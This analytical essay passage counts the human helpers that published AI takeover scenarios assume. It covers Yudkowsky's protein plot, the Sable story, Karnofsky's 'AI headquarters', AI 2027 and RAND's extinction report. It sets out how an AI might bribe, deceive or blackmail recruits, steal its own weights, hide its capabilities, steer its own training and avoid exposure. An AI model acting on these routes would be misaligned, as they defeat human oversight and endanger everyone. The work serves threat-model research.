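All of this assumes that AI continues to run on chips from factories like TSMC's. Cotra thinks a much more intelligent AI might skip that stage by directing people and robots in laboratory research until they produced tiny, partly biological machines that could copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but he compares it to building a bird. Airplanes outperform birds in several ways, but engineers still can't make a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. He suspects a new kind of technology would take decades to develop.

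This is probably the largest disagreement, because the others become irrelevant if Cotra is right. It is also the hardest to test in advance. There are records of robot production and repair costs, but no comparable figures for an invention that nobody has made.

### What each would watch

Both would follow the number of humanoid robots and how well they work. Cotra wants one graph of the quality of robot hands and another of production. She would also watch whether robots get better at handling small changes in their surroundings, and would make her forecast later if that progress stopped.

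Lee cares most about robots' cost and ease of repair. Many cheap, reliable humanoids would change his mind even if their hands were poor, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. Rapid progress in specialized robots with few humanoids would strengthen his view, since it would suggest that companies still needed people for the last 1% of the work. Cotra would count any automation of the industry as progress toward self-sufficiency, so the same progress in specialized robots could make both of them more confident in their opposing views.

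She also wants somebody to map the whole chain and count how many people could die today without affecting the AI systems, then repeat the count every year. Nobody seems to have done it. Hiring figures are a poor substitute, because the industry has been growing so fast that it could be hiring more people while needing fewer per chip, but they show no sign yet of data centers doing without people. Deloitte found that data centers' job advertisements rose by more than 180% for electrical technicians and by 56% for power-plant operators.

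### Robots in 2026

Cotra estimated current production of humanoid robots at thousands or tens of thousands and conceded that the robots were not very useful. Lee said that a simpler machine can usually do 90% of a factory job more cheaply, with a person bringing it the parts. By either account, humanoid robots could not currently replace the workers AI depends on.

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, called the humanoid market "nascent" and noted that many of its leading companies were Chinese. They estimated that millions of robots, including drones and self-driving cars, were already in use, and they worry that an AI could take these over through a software update. Most of these robots can drive, fly or clean a floor but cannot swap out a server, so they would be more useful to an AI for an attack than for maintaining its own hardware. Vermeer and colleagues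 recommend steering designers toward specialized robots, which would also leave an AI more dependent on people.

Designers of data centers in orbit have to plan for repairs with hardly anyone on site. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) proposes standard parts that robots can swap, with visiting robotic vehicles to replace local robots that fail. According to the paper, engineers still have to develop robots that can recover other robots. At the largest scale, the design also calls for warehouses, repair facilities and technical staff. A data center on the ground could use the same standard parts, which would make it easier for robots to maintain than one designed for human technicians.

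### Ruling people who still go to work

Before killing everyone, an AI would need to be self-sufficient, or at least have enough robots and spare parts to become so, but it could take control without either. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly rule the world securely while people still did essential physical work. They could also get people to build the missing robots and factories, as happens in the scenario *AI 2027*.

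The workers would have some power over such an AI, but how much would depend on where they worked. Technicians could switch off a data center in minutes, if they could get past any guards and knew which one to switch off. Power workers could act nearly as fast, but they would often also be cutting off electricity to their own families and the local hospital. A strike at a chip factory would take months or years to hurt the AI, which could use that time to break the strike or find replacements. Many workers would also see no reason to stop working, since their orders would still come from a familiar employer and their pay would still arrive.

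These workers could lose leverage over a misaligned AI as robots improve. Vermeer and colleagues warn that if robots take over repair work, too few trained people may remain to restore essential services after an attack. People could then become more dependent on the AI, even as it needed less human help.

An AI could not threaten or bribe tens of millions of workers one by one, so it would have to leave much of the ordinary economy in place, including shops, schools and wages. But paying a thousand workers $50,000 a year each would cost $50 million a year, about three times what Christina Chapman's laptop farm brought in over its three years. Cotra thinks the number of workers an AI would need is worth tracking because, once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough.

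## How many helpers the published takeover scenarios assume

Anyone who writes a takeover scenario has to decide what the AI cannot do itself and who will do it instead. Few writers count the helpers this would require, but four well-known scenarios give enough detail for a rough estimate. In one, the AI recruits a single stranger. In another, it hardly needs to recruit anyone because governments and companies let it use much of their industry.

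Each scenario needs three counts of helpers, because a single total would hide too much. The number of people an AI has to recruit shows how much persuading it must do. The number who help by doing their ordinary jobs shows how much it still depends on the rest of the world. The number who must know the plan largely determines the risk that somebody reveals it.

### Yudkowsky's single stranger

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) assumes the fewest helpers, with an example in which the AI recruits one person. Published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit he founded, it lists reasons to expect a powerful AI to kill everyone. In the example, an AI with internet access emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order. It then bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix the proteins. The mixture forms microscopic machinery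 that builds better machinery, copies itself and carries out the attack.

Unless the AI has stolen an account, it needs someone's name and money to place the orders. Staff at the firms make and pack the proteins, and couriers deliver the parcels. The stranger has to receive the parcels, find somewhere to work and mix the proteins. Yudkowsky mentions only the stranger and the firms. If the AI split its order among three firms, with five people working on it at each and three couriers delivering the parcels, 19 people would take part. The AI would have recruited only one of them, and none would know the plan.

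Yudkowsky treats finding a stranger to help as the easy part of the plan. Evidence from RentAHuman supports this for short errands, and a helper who doesn't know about the plan doesn't add to *N* in the exposure formula. It is less certain that a stranger could do the laboratory work, since most beginners in the Active Site trial failed at harder tasks. However, an AI that could design the proteins could presumably allow for an unskilled helper.

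#### What nanotechnology does to the count

The low count depends on the AI having mastered nanotechnology, here meaning that it can build machines molecule by molecule. One person doing an unskilled job is then enough help for a decisive attack. The AI also doesn't need power stations, chip factories or mines, because the new machines run on sunlight and copy themselves from common elements in the air. Without nanotechnology, one stranger's help would not be enough for a decisive attack, and an AI that killed everyone would face the problem Jeffrey Heninger described, that nobody would be left to maintain its computers. The number of people it needed would rise from one to the tens of millions who now keep AI running.

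Yudkowsky says that fairly detailed analysis supports the idea that such machines are physically possible. The best-known analysis is the engineer Eric Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems*. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, replied that no tool could place individual atoms as precisely as Drexler's designs required. The two never settled the matter, and nobody has built such a machine since.

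AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, which answers the objection that even a superintelligence could not predict how a protein would fold. Yudkowsky notes that he now hears this objection less often. But designing a set of proteins that assemble themselves into a working factory requires much more than predicting the shape of a protein.

The AI would also have to succeed with very little practice. According to MIRI's list, developers could not train an AI through a million failed attempts at nanotechnology, so the skill would have to carry over from other work. GPT-5 and Ginkgo's laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures to make an existing process cheaper. If Yudkowsky's AI needed even 20 attempts, it would still need only one helper, but that stranger would receive 20 sets of parcels and might start to wonder what they were for.

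Yudkowsky calls his example a lower bound, meaning that a sufficiently intelligent AI could do at least this well and would probably find a better plan. A flaw in the protein plan would therefore not reassure him. But we can't estimate how many helpers a plan would need if nobody can describe it, and his argument that one person would be enough depends on his assumption about the AI's abilities.

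### Sable's many acquaintances

Three years later, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote a scenario involving far more people. The middle part of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, follows Sable, an AI that a fictional company, Galvanic, has just finished training. SuperSummary's study guide to the book describes Sable's actions chapter by chapter.

Sable starts less capable than the AI in the protein example but well beyond any person. Galvanic runs it on 200,000 GPUs for 16 hours to work on hard mathematical problems. A person would need about 14,000 years to think as many words as Sable does in that run, according to quotations in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, but holds back to avoid attention.

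AI in Context retold the story in a 40-minute video and made Sable more like a current language model, with many separate copies instead of one enormous mind. The video's producers argue that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough for a dangerous scenario. If they are right, an AI would not need an exotic design to recruit the story's many helpers, though it would need to be very good at handling people.

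#### Computers and money

Galvanic's engineers are the first to help, though nobody recruits them. During the overnight test, Sable repeats certain thoughts as it solves problems, so that the next round of training will strengthen those thoughts in later versions. The engineers are pleased with the results and go ahead with the training. Galvanic then releases the model, and its corporate customers install it on their own networks.

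Copies of Sable steal the file that contains the model, perhaps with the help of corporate spies or by hiding it in ordinary file transfers. They obtain 2,000 GPUs, 1% of those used in the overnight test, through some mix of stolen cryptocurrency, bank fraud, blackmail and diverted computing capacity. These methods require different people. Blackmail requires at least one frightened person with something to offer, and bank fraud usually requires an account in somebody's name. Diverting capacity from an existing data center may require no recruits, because technicians there already maintain the machines.

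Sable has good reason to steal, because renting 2,000 high-end GPUs at $2 an hour each, roughly a 2025 price, would cost about $35 million a year. Christina Chapman's laptop farm took in about $5.7 million a year, so paying that rent would require about six operations of that size.

Sable earns some money legitimately through copies of a smaller public model, Sable-mini, which pose as remote freelancers and attend job interviews with generated video. Other copies run scams. SuperSummary does not mention anyone who lends the freelancers a name or receives their pay, but North Korea's workers needed such people, and Sable probably would too.

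#### Friends, criminals and a barn

For two months after Sable-mini's release, its copies gather human helpers and money. They befriend isolated individuals, run social media accounts through human proxies, influence lobbyists, and supply criminal groups with sophisticated tools. An intermediary sets up advanced robots in a remote barn, where Sable can do physical work unseen.

To get laboratory work done, Sable bribes researchers, pays for questionable laboratories abroad, and promotes both AI-run laboratory software and robotic laboratories, all at the same time. Suppose, for illustration, that each of four routes independently had a 30% chance of success and a 10% chance of exposing Sable. The chance that at least one worked would be 76%, but the chance of exposure would be 34%. Any AI that tried several routes would face the same trade-off, unless the people on each route knew so little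 that they could expose only their own part.

The attack is a pandemic that begins with a researcher at a virology institute in San Francisco who believes he is making something beneficial. Police later arrest him. He says an AI suggested the idea, but the logs contain repeated warnings against it from his own model. A distracted security monitor and some neighbors playing bagpipes on a dare from an AI cult help the infection get out. The researcher is an insider because he has the skill and the laboratory, and an unwitting helper because he is wrong about what his work is for.

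This looks like the weakest part of the plan because it depends on a trained person misunderstanding his own work and on several small accidents. Sable's other routes would partly make up for that. On the book's website, *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* argues that closing one route would not stop a superintelligence for long, because it could pay a laboratory in another country enough to take the order, start a cult or religion, or buy robots and have them build a secret laboratory.

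These alternatives would need different numbers of people. A foreign laboratory would bring perhaps a few dozen staff who already had the right skills. A cult could bring thousands of followers, though Aum Shinrikyo had that many and still failed at biological weapons. Robots would need the fewest people, but someone would still have to sell them, deliver them and own the building. Today's robots also could not set up a laboratory without human help.

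#### Two headcounts for one story

Neither SuperSummary nor the authors' website gives a total number of helpers. A stripped-down version of the scenario might need only about a dozen: three people who lend names and accounts, an intermediary for the barn, three laboratory workers, and five people who run social media accounts or create distractions. The full version, with its criminal groups, lobbyists and lonely people, would involve at least hundreds and probably thousands. None of them has to know that an AI is trying to take over. The bribed researchers and the criminals would know they were breaking rules, which would give them a reason to keep quiet.

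The larger headcount covers everyone who keeps civilization going. Sable needs too many of them to kill them all, so it looks for a disease that lets it choose whom to save. Most people survive at first, but the sick need treatments, which Sable-mini designs using every GPU in the world. Six months after the outbreak, 10% of the population has died, and the shortage of workers has ended all resistance to automation. Factories then start making humanoid robots, and the number of robots grows as more people die.

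During this period Sable no longer has to persuade anyone in secret. Doctors, engineers and officials give it what it needs because their lives depend on it. They far outnumber the story's other helpers, and Sable recruited them by creating an emergency.

Sable does not become superintelligent until three years after it leaves Galvanic's laboratory. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* says the story could plausibly have gone straight from the overnight test to superintelligence, and that the authors chose the slower version partly because a sudden leap would have seemed less believable. The faster version would have removed almost every recruit. The authors present the details as illustrations and only the ending as a prediction, so they would not defend the helper counts, whether the dozen or the thousands.

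### Karnofsky's population of AIs

Holden Karnofsky does without superintelligence altogether. In his 2022 essay on Cold Takes, the AI systems are about as capable as people, but there are a great many of them. He assumes that the first human-level system appears around 2036, that training it takes 10^30 computing operations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computers that trained it could then supply

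**10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds**

of running time, or about 300 million years. That would be enough to run some 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population.

These copies would run on servers that people could switch off, so Karnofsky thinks they would need an "AI headquarters", one or more sites where they could operate servers, do research and eventually build robots and weapons without interference. Most of the helpers in his scenario are needed for this step.

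#### Who provides the headquarters

In the simplest arrangement, human allies rent servers and buy property in their own names, which would make the danger hard for the authorities to see. The AI systems would give these allies inventions and instructions for making money. Karnofsky suggests the AI systems could win them over by manipulation, deception, threats or sincere promises. They might tell people that AI will probably end up in charge and that its friends will do better.

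Anyone who accepted that promise would be a knowing accomplice, whereas recruits in the other three scenarios never have to understand what they are part of. If ten people knew, and each had the illustrative 1% chance a year of exposing the plan, the chance of exposure over two years would be about 18%. Karnofsky's AI systems could reduce that risk by deceiving most of their allies and making the promise only to those whose position required it.

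Karnofsky thinks AI might use threats to gain the cooperation of political leaders and the heads of companies that run large numbers of AI systems. One such person could provide authority that no number of hired strangers could. Karnofsky also imagines a deal with a government. A few officials would make the decision, and soldiers, police and inspectors would then protect the site as part of their jobs.

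Another of his options needs no new allies. AI systems that found flaws in a company's security could use that company's servers as their headquarters while appearing to do their normal work. The company's staff would keep paying for the electricity and replacing broken machines. They would be unwitting helpers, like Galvanic's engineers.

Karnofsky says a fairly modest amount of secure property could house a huge population of AI systems. That seems optimistic with present chips. An H100 can do around 10^15 operations a second at best, enough for about ten copies on his assumptions. A million copies would need 100,000 H100s, which is a tenth of the computing power at OpenAI's site in Abilene and would draw about 150 megawatts, including cooling. Chips in 2036 should be better, and a few thousand copies could do a lot of damage. But a site for millions would need builders, a power company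 and permanent technicians as well as a friendly owner.

#### When there are few AI systems

Karnofsky also considers a world that keeps human-level AI scarce. One AI breaks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruits "a few human allies" and starts to earn money. The allies rent more servers until they are running a very large number of AI systems. The allies might look like a small financial firm to an outsider.

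This is the closest he comes to giving a number, and it is plausible for the early stage. Chapman served hundreds of jobs from one house, and one person can sign for a company. People can rent servers online without visiting the data center, as Karnofsky points out, and its existing staff will look after them. The allies would not need to know they were working for an AI, as long as the trading strategies made money and nobody asked who had written them.

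#### The people between an idea and a product

The essay *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* questions how much hundreds of millions of AI researchers would achieve. Before a design makes money, engineers have to refine it through prototypes, obtain the parts and manufacture it. A drug needs trials and official approval, and most products need somebody to sell them. People do much of this work. New drugs have taken around 10 to 15 years to reach the market and new energy technologies decades, although an app may take only weeks. The author expects the first developer's lead over its rivals to last between six months and two years.

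The money could arrive early because, as the author concedes, a company could borrow against its new inventions long before it had anything to sell. A hostile AI could also skip marketing and safety trials, but not manufacturing, and robots or weapons would need thousands of parts from suppliers with their own staff. Karnofsky answers that people might build the robots themselves, either as the AI's allies or without knowing that the machines contained hidden controls. The objection therefore adds many unwitting workers to his scenario, but not necessarily any accomplices. It also makes the scenario take longer, which gives people more chances to examine a robot closely.

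*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* suggests that governments might provide the headquarters. Karnofsky's training run would cost about $10 trillion at 2021 prices, a tenth of the world's annual output. If computing costs continued to halve every 2.5 to four years, the run would still cost between about $160 billion and $740 billion in 2036. The author concludes that governments would be heavily involved and, fearing attack by a rival power, might build fortified research sites with their own electricity supply. The staff might be isolated from the outside world and might put their country's interests above everyone else's.

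Such a site would meet most of Karnofsky's requirements before the AI recruited anybody. The staff would be guarding it against foreign enemies, with orders to keep outsiders away, including people who might otherwise notice that something was wrong. The author doubts that the scenario needs hundreds of millions of copies, and still finds an AI takeover plausible.

### The willing economies of *AI 2027*

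In *AI 2027*, governments go further and build the AI's industry for it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published this scenario in April 2025. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its AI research and soon has systems far more capable than people. In the darker of the two endings, OpenBrain's staff find signs that the latest system is working against them, but a small committee of executives and officials decides to keep using it because a Chinese rival is close behind.

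From then on, the AI has to hide its aims but little of its work. It designs its own successor, gives good advice and becomes hard to do without. The American and Chinese governments open special zones where AI can direct the building of factories and robots, because each fears that the other will get ahead. Their AI systems eventually negotiate a treaty and a joint successor, Consensus-1, which both governments expect to keep the peace but which serves neither of them. *My response to AI 2027* (2025), by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, quotes a passage in which Consensus-1 spends about three months expanding around people, covering prairies and icecaps with factories, before it kills them.

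#### Who builds the robots

In a podcast interview, as summarized by Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo imagines car factories switching to making robots, which have similar components, as factories switched to military goods in wartime. Superintelligent systems in a data center would control the best existing robots as they welded and assembled new ones. As an intermediate step, the AI might coach unskilled people through the work, like Cotra's thousand people with earpieces but on a far larger scale. Kokotajlo expects a robot economy within months.

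During the Second World War, Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan employed about 42,000 people at its peak and reached a rate of one bomber an hour about three years after construction began. About a million people now make vehicles and parts in the United States. Converting much of that industry, along with China's larger one, would involve millions of workers, not counting the miners, builders and electricity crews who supplied them. A superintelligence might shorten the schedule considerably, but people would still do the construction work until there were enough robots to take over.

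Almost none of these workers would need persuading, since their employers would pay them and their governments would approve. They would know that an AI was giving the instructions, and many might dislike it, but they would have no evidence of a hostile plan. The committee members come closest to being accomplices because they have seen a warning, but even they do not fit the term, since they take a terrible risk without wanting the outcome. By contrast, if a general or a company's chief executive used AI to seize power, at least that person would have to know about the plan.

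The exposure formula is of little use for assessing a plan like this, because hardly anybody knows enough to expose it. The people who might stop it are those who can interpret the warning signs and have the authority to act on them. In the scenario, there are at most a few dozen such people, and they are afraid of losing a race.

That makes continued official approval the step most likely to fail. *AI 2027* has a second ending in which the committee decides to slow down, and that one decision changes the outcome. Companies have since shown that they will sometimes pause. OpenAI stopped some training in 2026 after its agents misbehaved, though it later resumed part of the training. But a pause of a few weeks is much easier than giving up the lead in a race with a rival country.

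Buterin questions the last stage instead. In the scenario, technology advances enormously within a few years, and he argues that people would then have far better defenses too, so the attack is far from certain to succeed. He accepts that some of the defenses he proposes would be unrealistic to deploy quickly in today's world. The defenses would also have to work without relying on the attacking AI, which could be difficult if people had already handed it their factories and much of their government.

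### RAND's requirements for extinction

The four scenarios describe how an AI might succeed. RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer and two colleagues, starts from human extinction and works out what would have to be true for an AI to cause it. It examines nuclear war, disease and deliberate climate change as possible means. Vermeer says in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, his Scientific American article about the work, that pandemics and nuclear war worry him more than AI does.

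His main point is that humans are numerous and live almost everywhere. A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive. To kill the survivors, an AI would probably need helpers or machines in many places over a long period. Causing extinction is therefore more demanding than carrying out a single attack, though RAND did not rule it out.

Two of the four capabilities on RAND's list concern people directly. The AI would have to get people's help without being discovered, unless capable robots could do the work, and it would have to keep the machines running after the people who maintained them were dead. These requirements are hard to meet together, because an AI that still needed human helpers for the attack would probably not be ready to operate without them afterwards. Capable robots would solve both problems if they were common, but people would first have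 to build them.

The number of helpers would vary with the method. RAND takes seriously the possibility that an AI could use disinformation to influence the few people with authority over nuclear weapons. That would need very few helpers, all of them insiders and possibly all deceived. RAND also takes seriously the possibility that an AI could gain unauthorized control of nuclear systems, which might need no helpers. But it concludes that a single nuclear winter would be unlikely to cause extinction. Changing the climate enough to kill everyone would take an enormous industrial effort and a very large workforce.

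RAND finds it plausible that various human groups could one day carry out an attack using disease, but thinks an AI acting on its own would need capable robots to be widespread. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns on threats to humanity's survival, objects that an AI could hire or persuade people instead. The cases from RentAHuman and Europe suggest that it could hire some people, though for simple tasks. The evidence supports RAND's view more for skilled biological work, because the people able to do it are also the most likely to realize what it was for.

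### Control first, extinction later

The Observatory's larger objection is that RAND required human extinction, which is more than an AI would need to take control. Conquerors seldom kill everybody. They show enough force to make further resistance seem pointless, and people then obey. Once an AI was in control, it could take as long as it liked to do anything else, including causing extinction.

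The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, then surrendered. The Observatory calculates that the deaths of about 0.01% of the population were enough to bring about the surrender.

This is a good argument about how many people an AI would have to kill, but it is less useful for estimating how many helpers it would need. The bombing worked because Germany had more bombers, crews to fly them and an army already in the country. An AI making a similar threat would need weapons that people believed it could use again, which would require either a large force of robots or the cooperation of a military.

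The occupation after the surrender fits the Observatory's case better. Most Dutch officials stayed in their posts, which let a fairly small German administration run the country. An AI could likewise take over a working state along with its civil servants, police and power engineers. If it later wanted everyone dead, it could first have people build robots to replace them, or order a small group to make a weapon under some pretext.

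The Observatory also complains that RAND studied only three methods and then drew conclusions about an AI that might think of others. Yudkowsky makes a similar complaint about his critics. The complaint is fair, but an unknown method could just as easily need more people as fewer.

### The counts side by side

The table separates figures that the scenarios' authors give from those inferred from their steps. The judgments in the last column are all inferred.

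| Scenario | Capability assumed | People involved | How many must know | Step most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's mail order | Mastery of nanotechnology with little practice | Authors' count: 1 recruit, plus staff at several firms. Inferred: about 20 people in all | Authors' count: none | Getting the machinery to work |
| Sable | Far beyond any person in research and persuasion; superintelligent after three years | No total from the authors. Inferred: a dozen to thousands of recruits, then most of the world's workforce | Inferred: none | Getting laboratory work done by people who misunderstand it |
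| Karnofsky, many AI systems | Human level, with several hundred million copies | No total from the author. Inferred: dozens of recruits or more, plus thousands of factory and data-center workers | Inferred: from none to about ten | Building robots and weapons before anyone examines them |
| Karnofsky, few AI systems | Human level, with skill at breaking into servers | Author's count: "a few human allies" to begin with | Inferred: from none to a few | Growing from a small firm into a large force unnoticed |
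| *AI 2027* | Superintelligence with government backing | Inferred: millions of workers, almost none recruited | Inferred: none | Keeping official approval after the first warning |
| RAND's extinction cases | Persuasion or capable robots, and survival without maintainers | No total from the authors. Inferred: from a few officials to whole industries | Inferred: none, if deception works | Staying in operation after everyone has died |
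| The Observatory's control first | Enough force to make resistance seem pointless | No total from the authors. Inferred: a robot force or part of a military, then an existing state and its workers | Inferred: from none to a few commanders | Making a threat that people believe |
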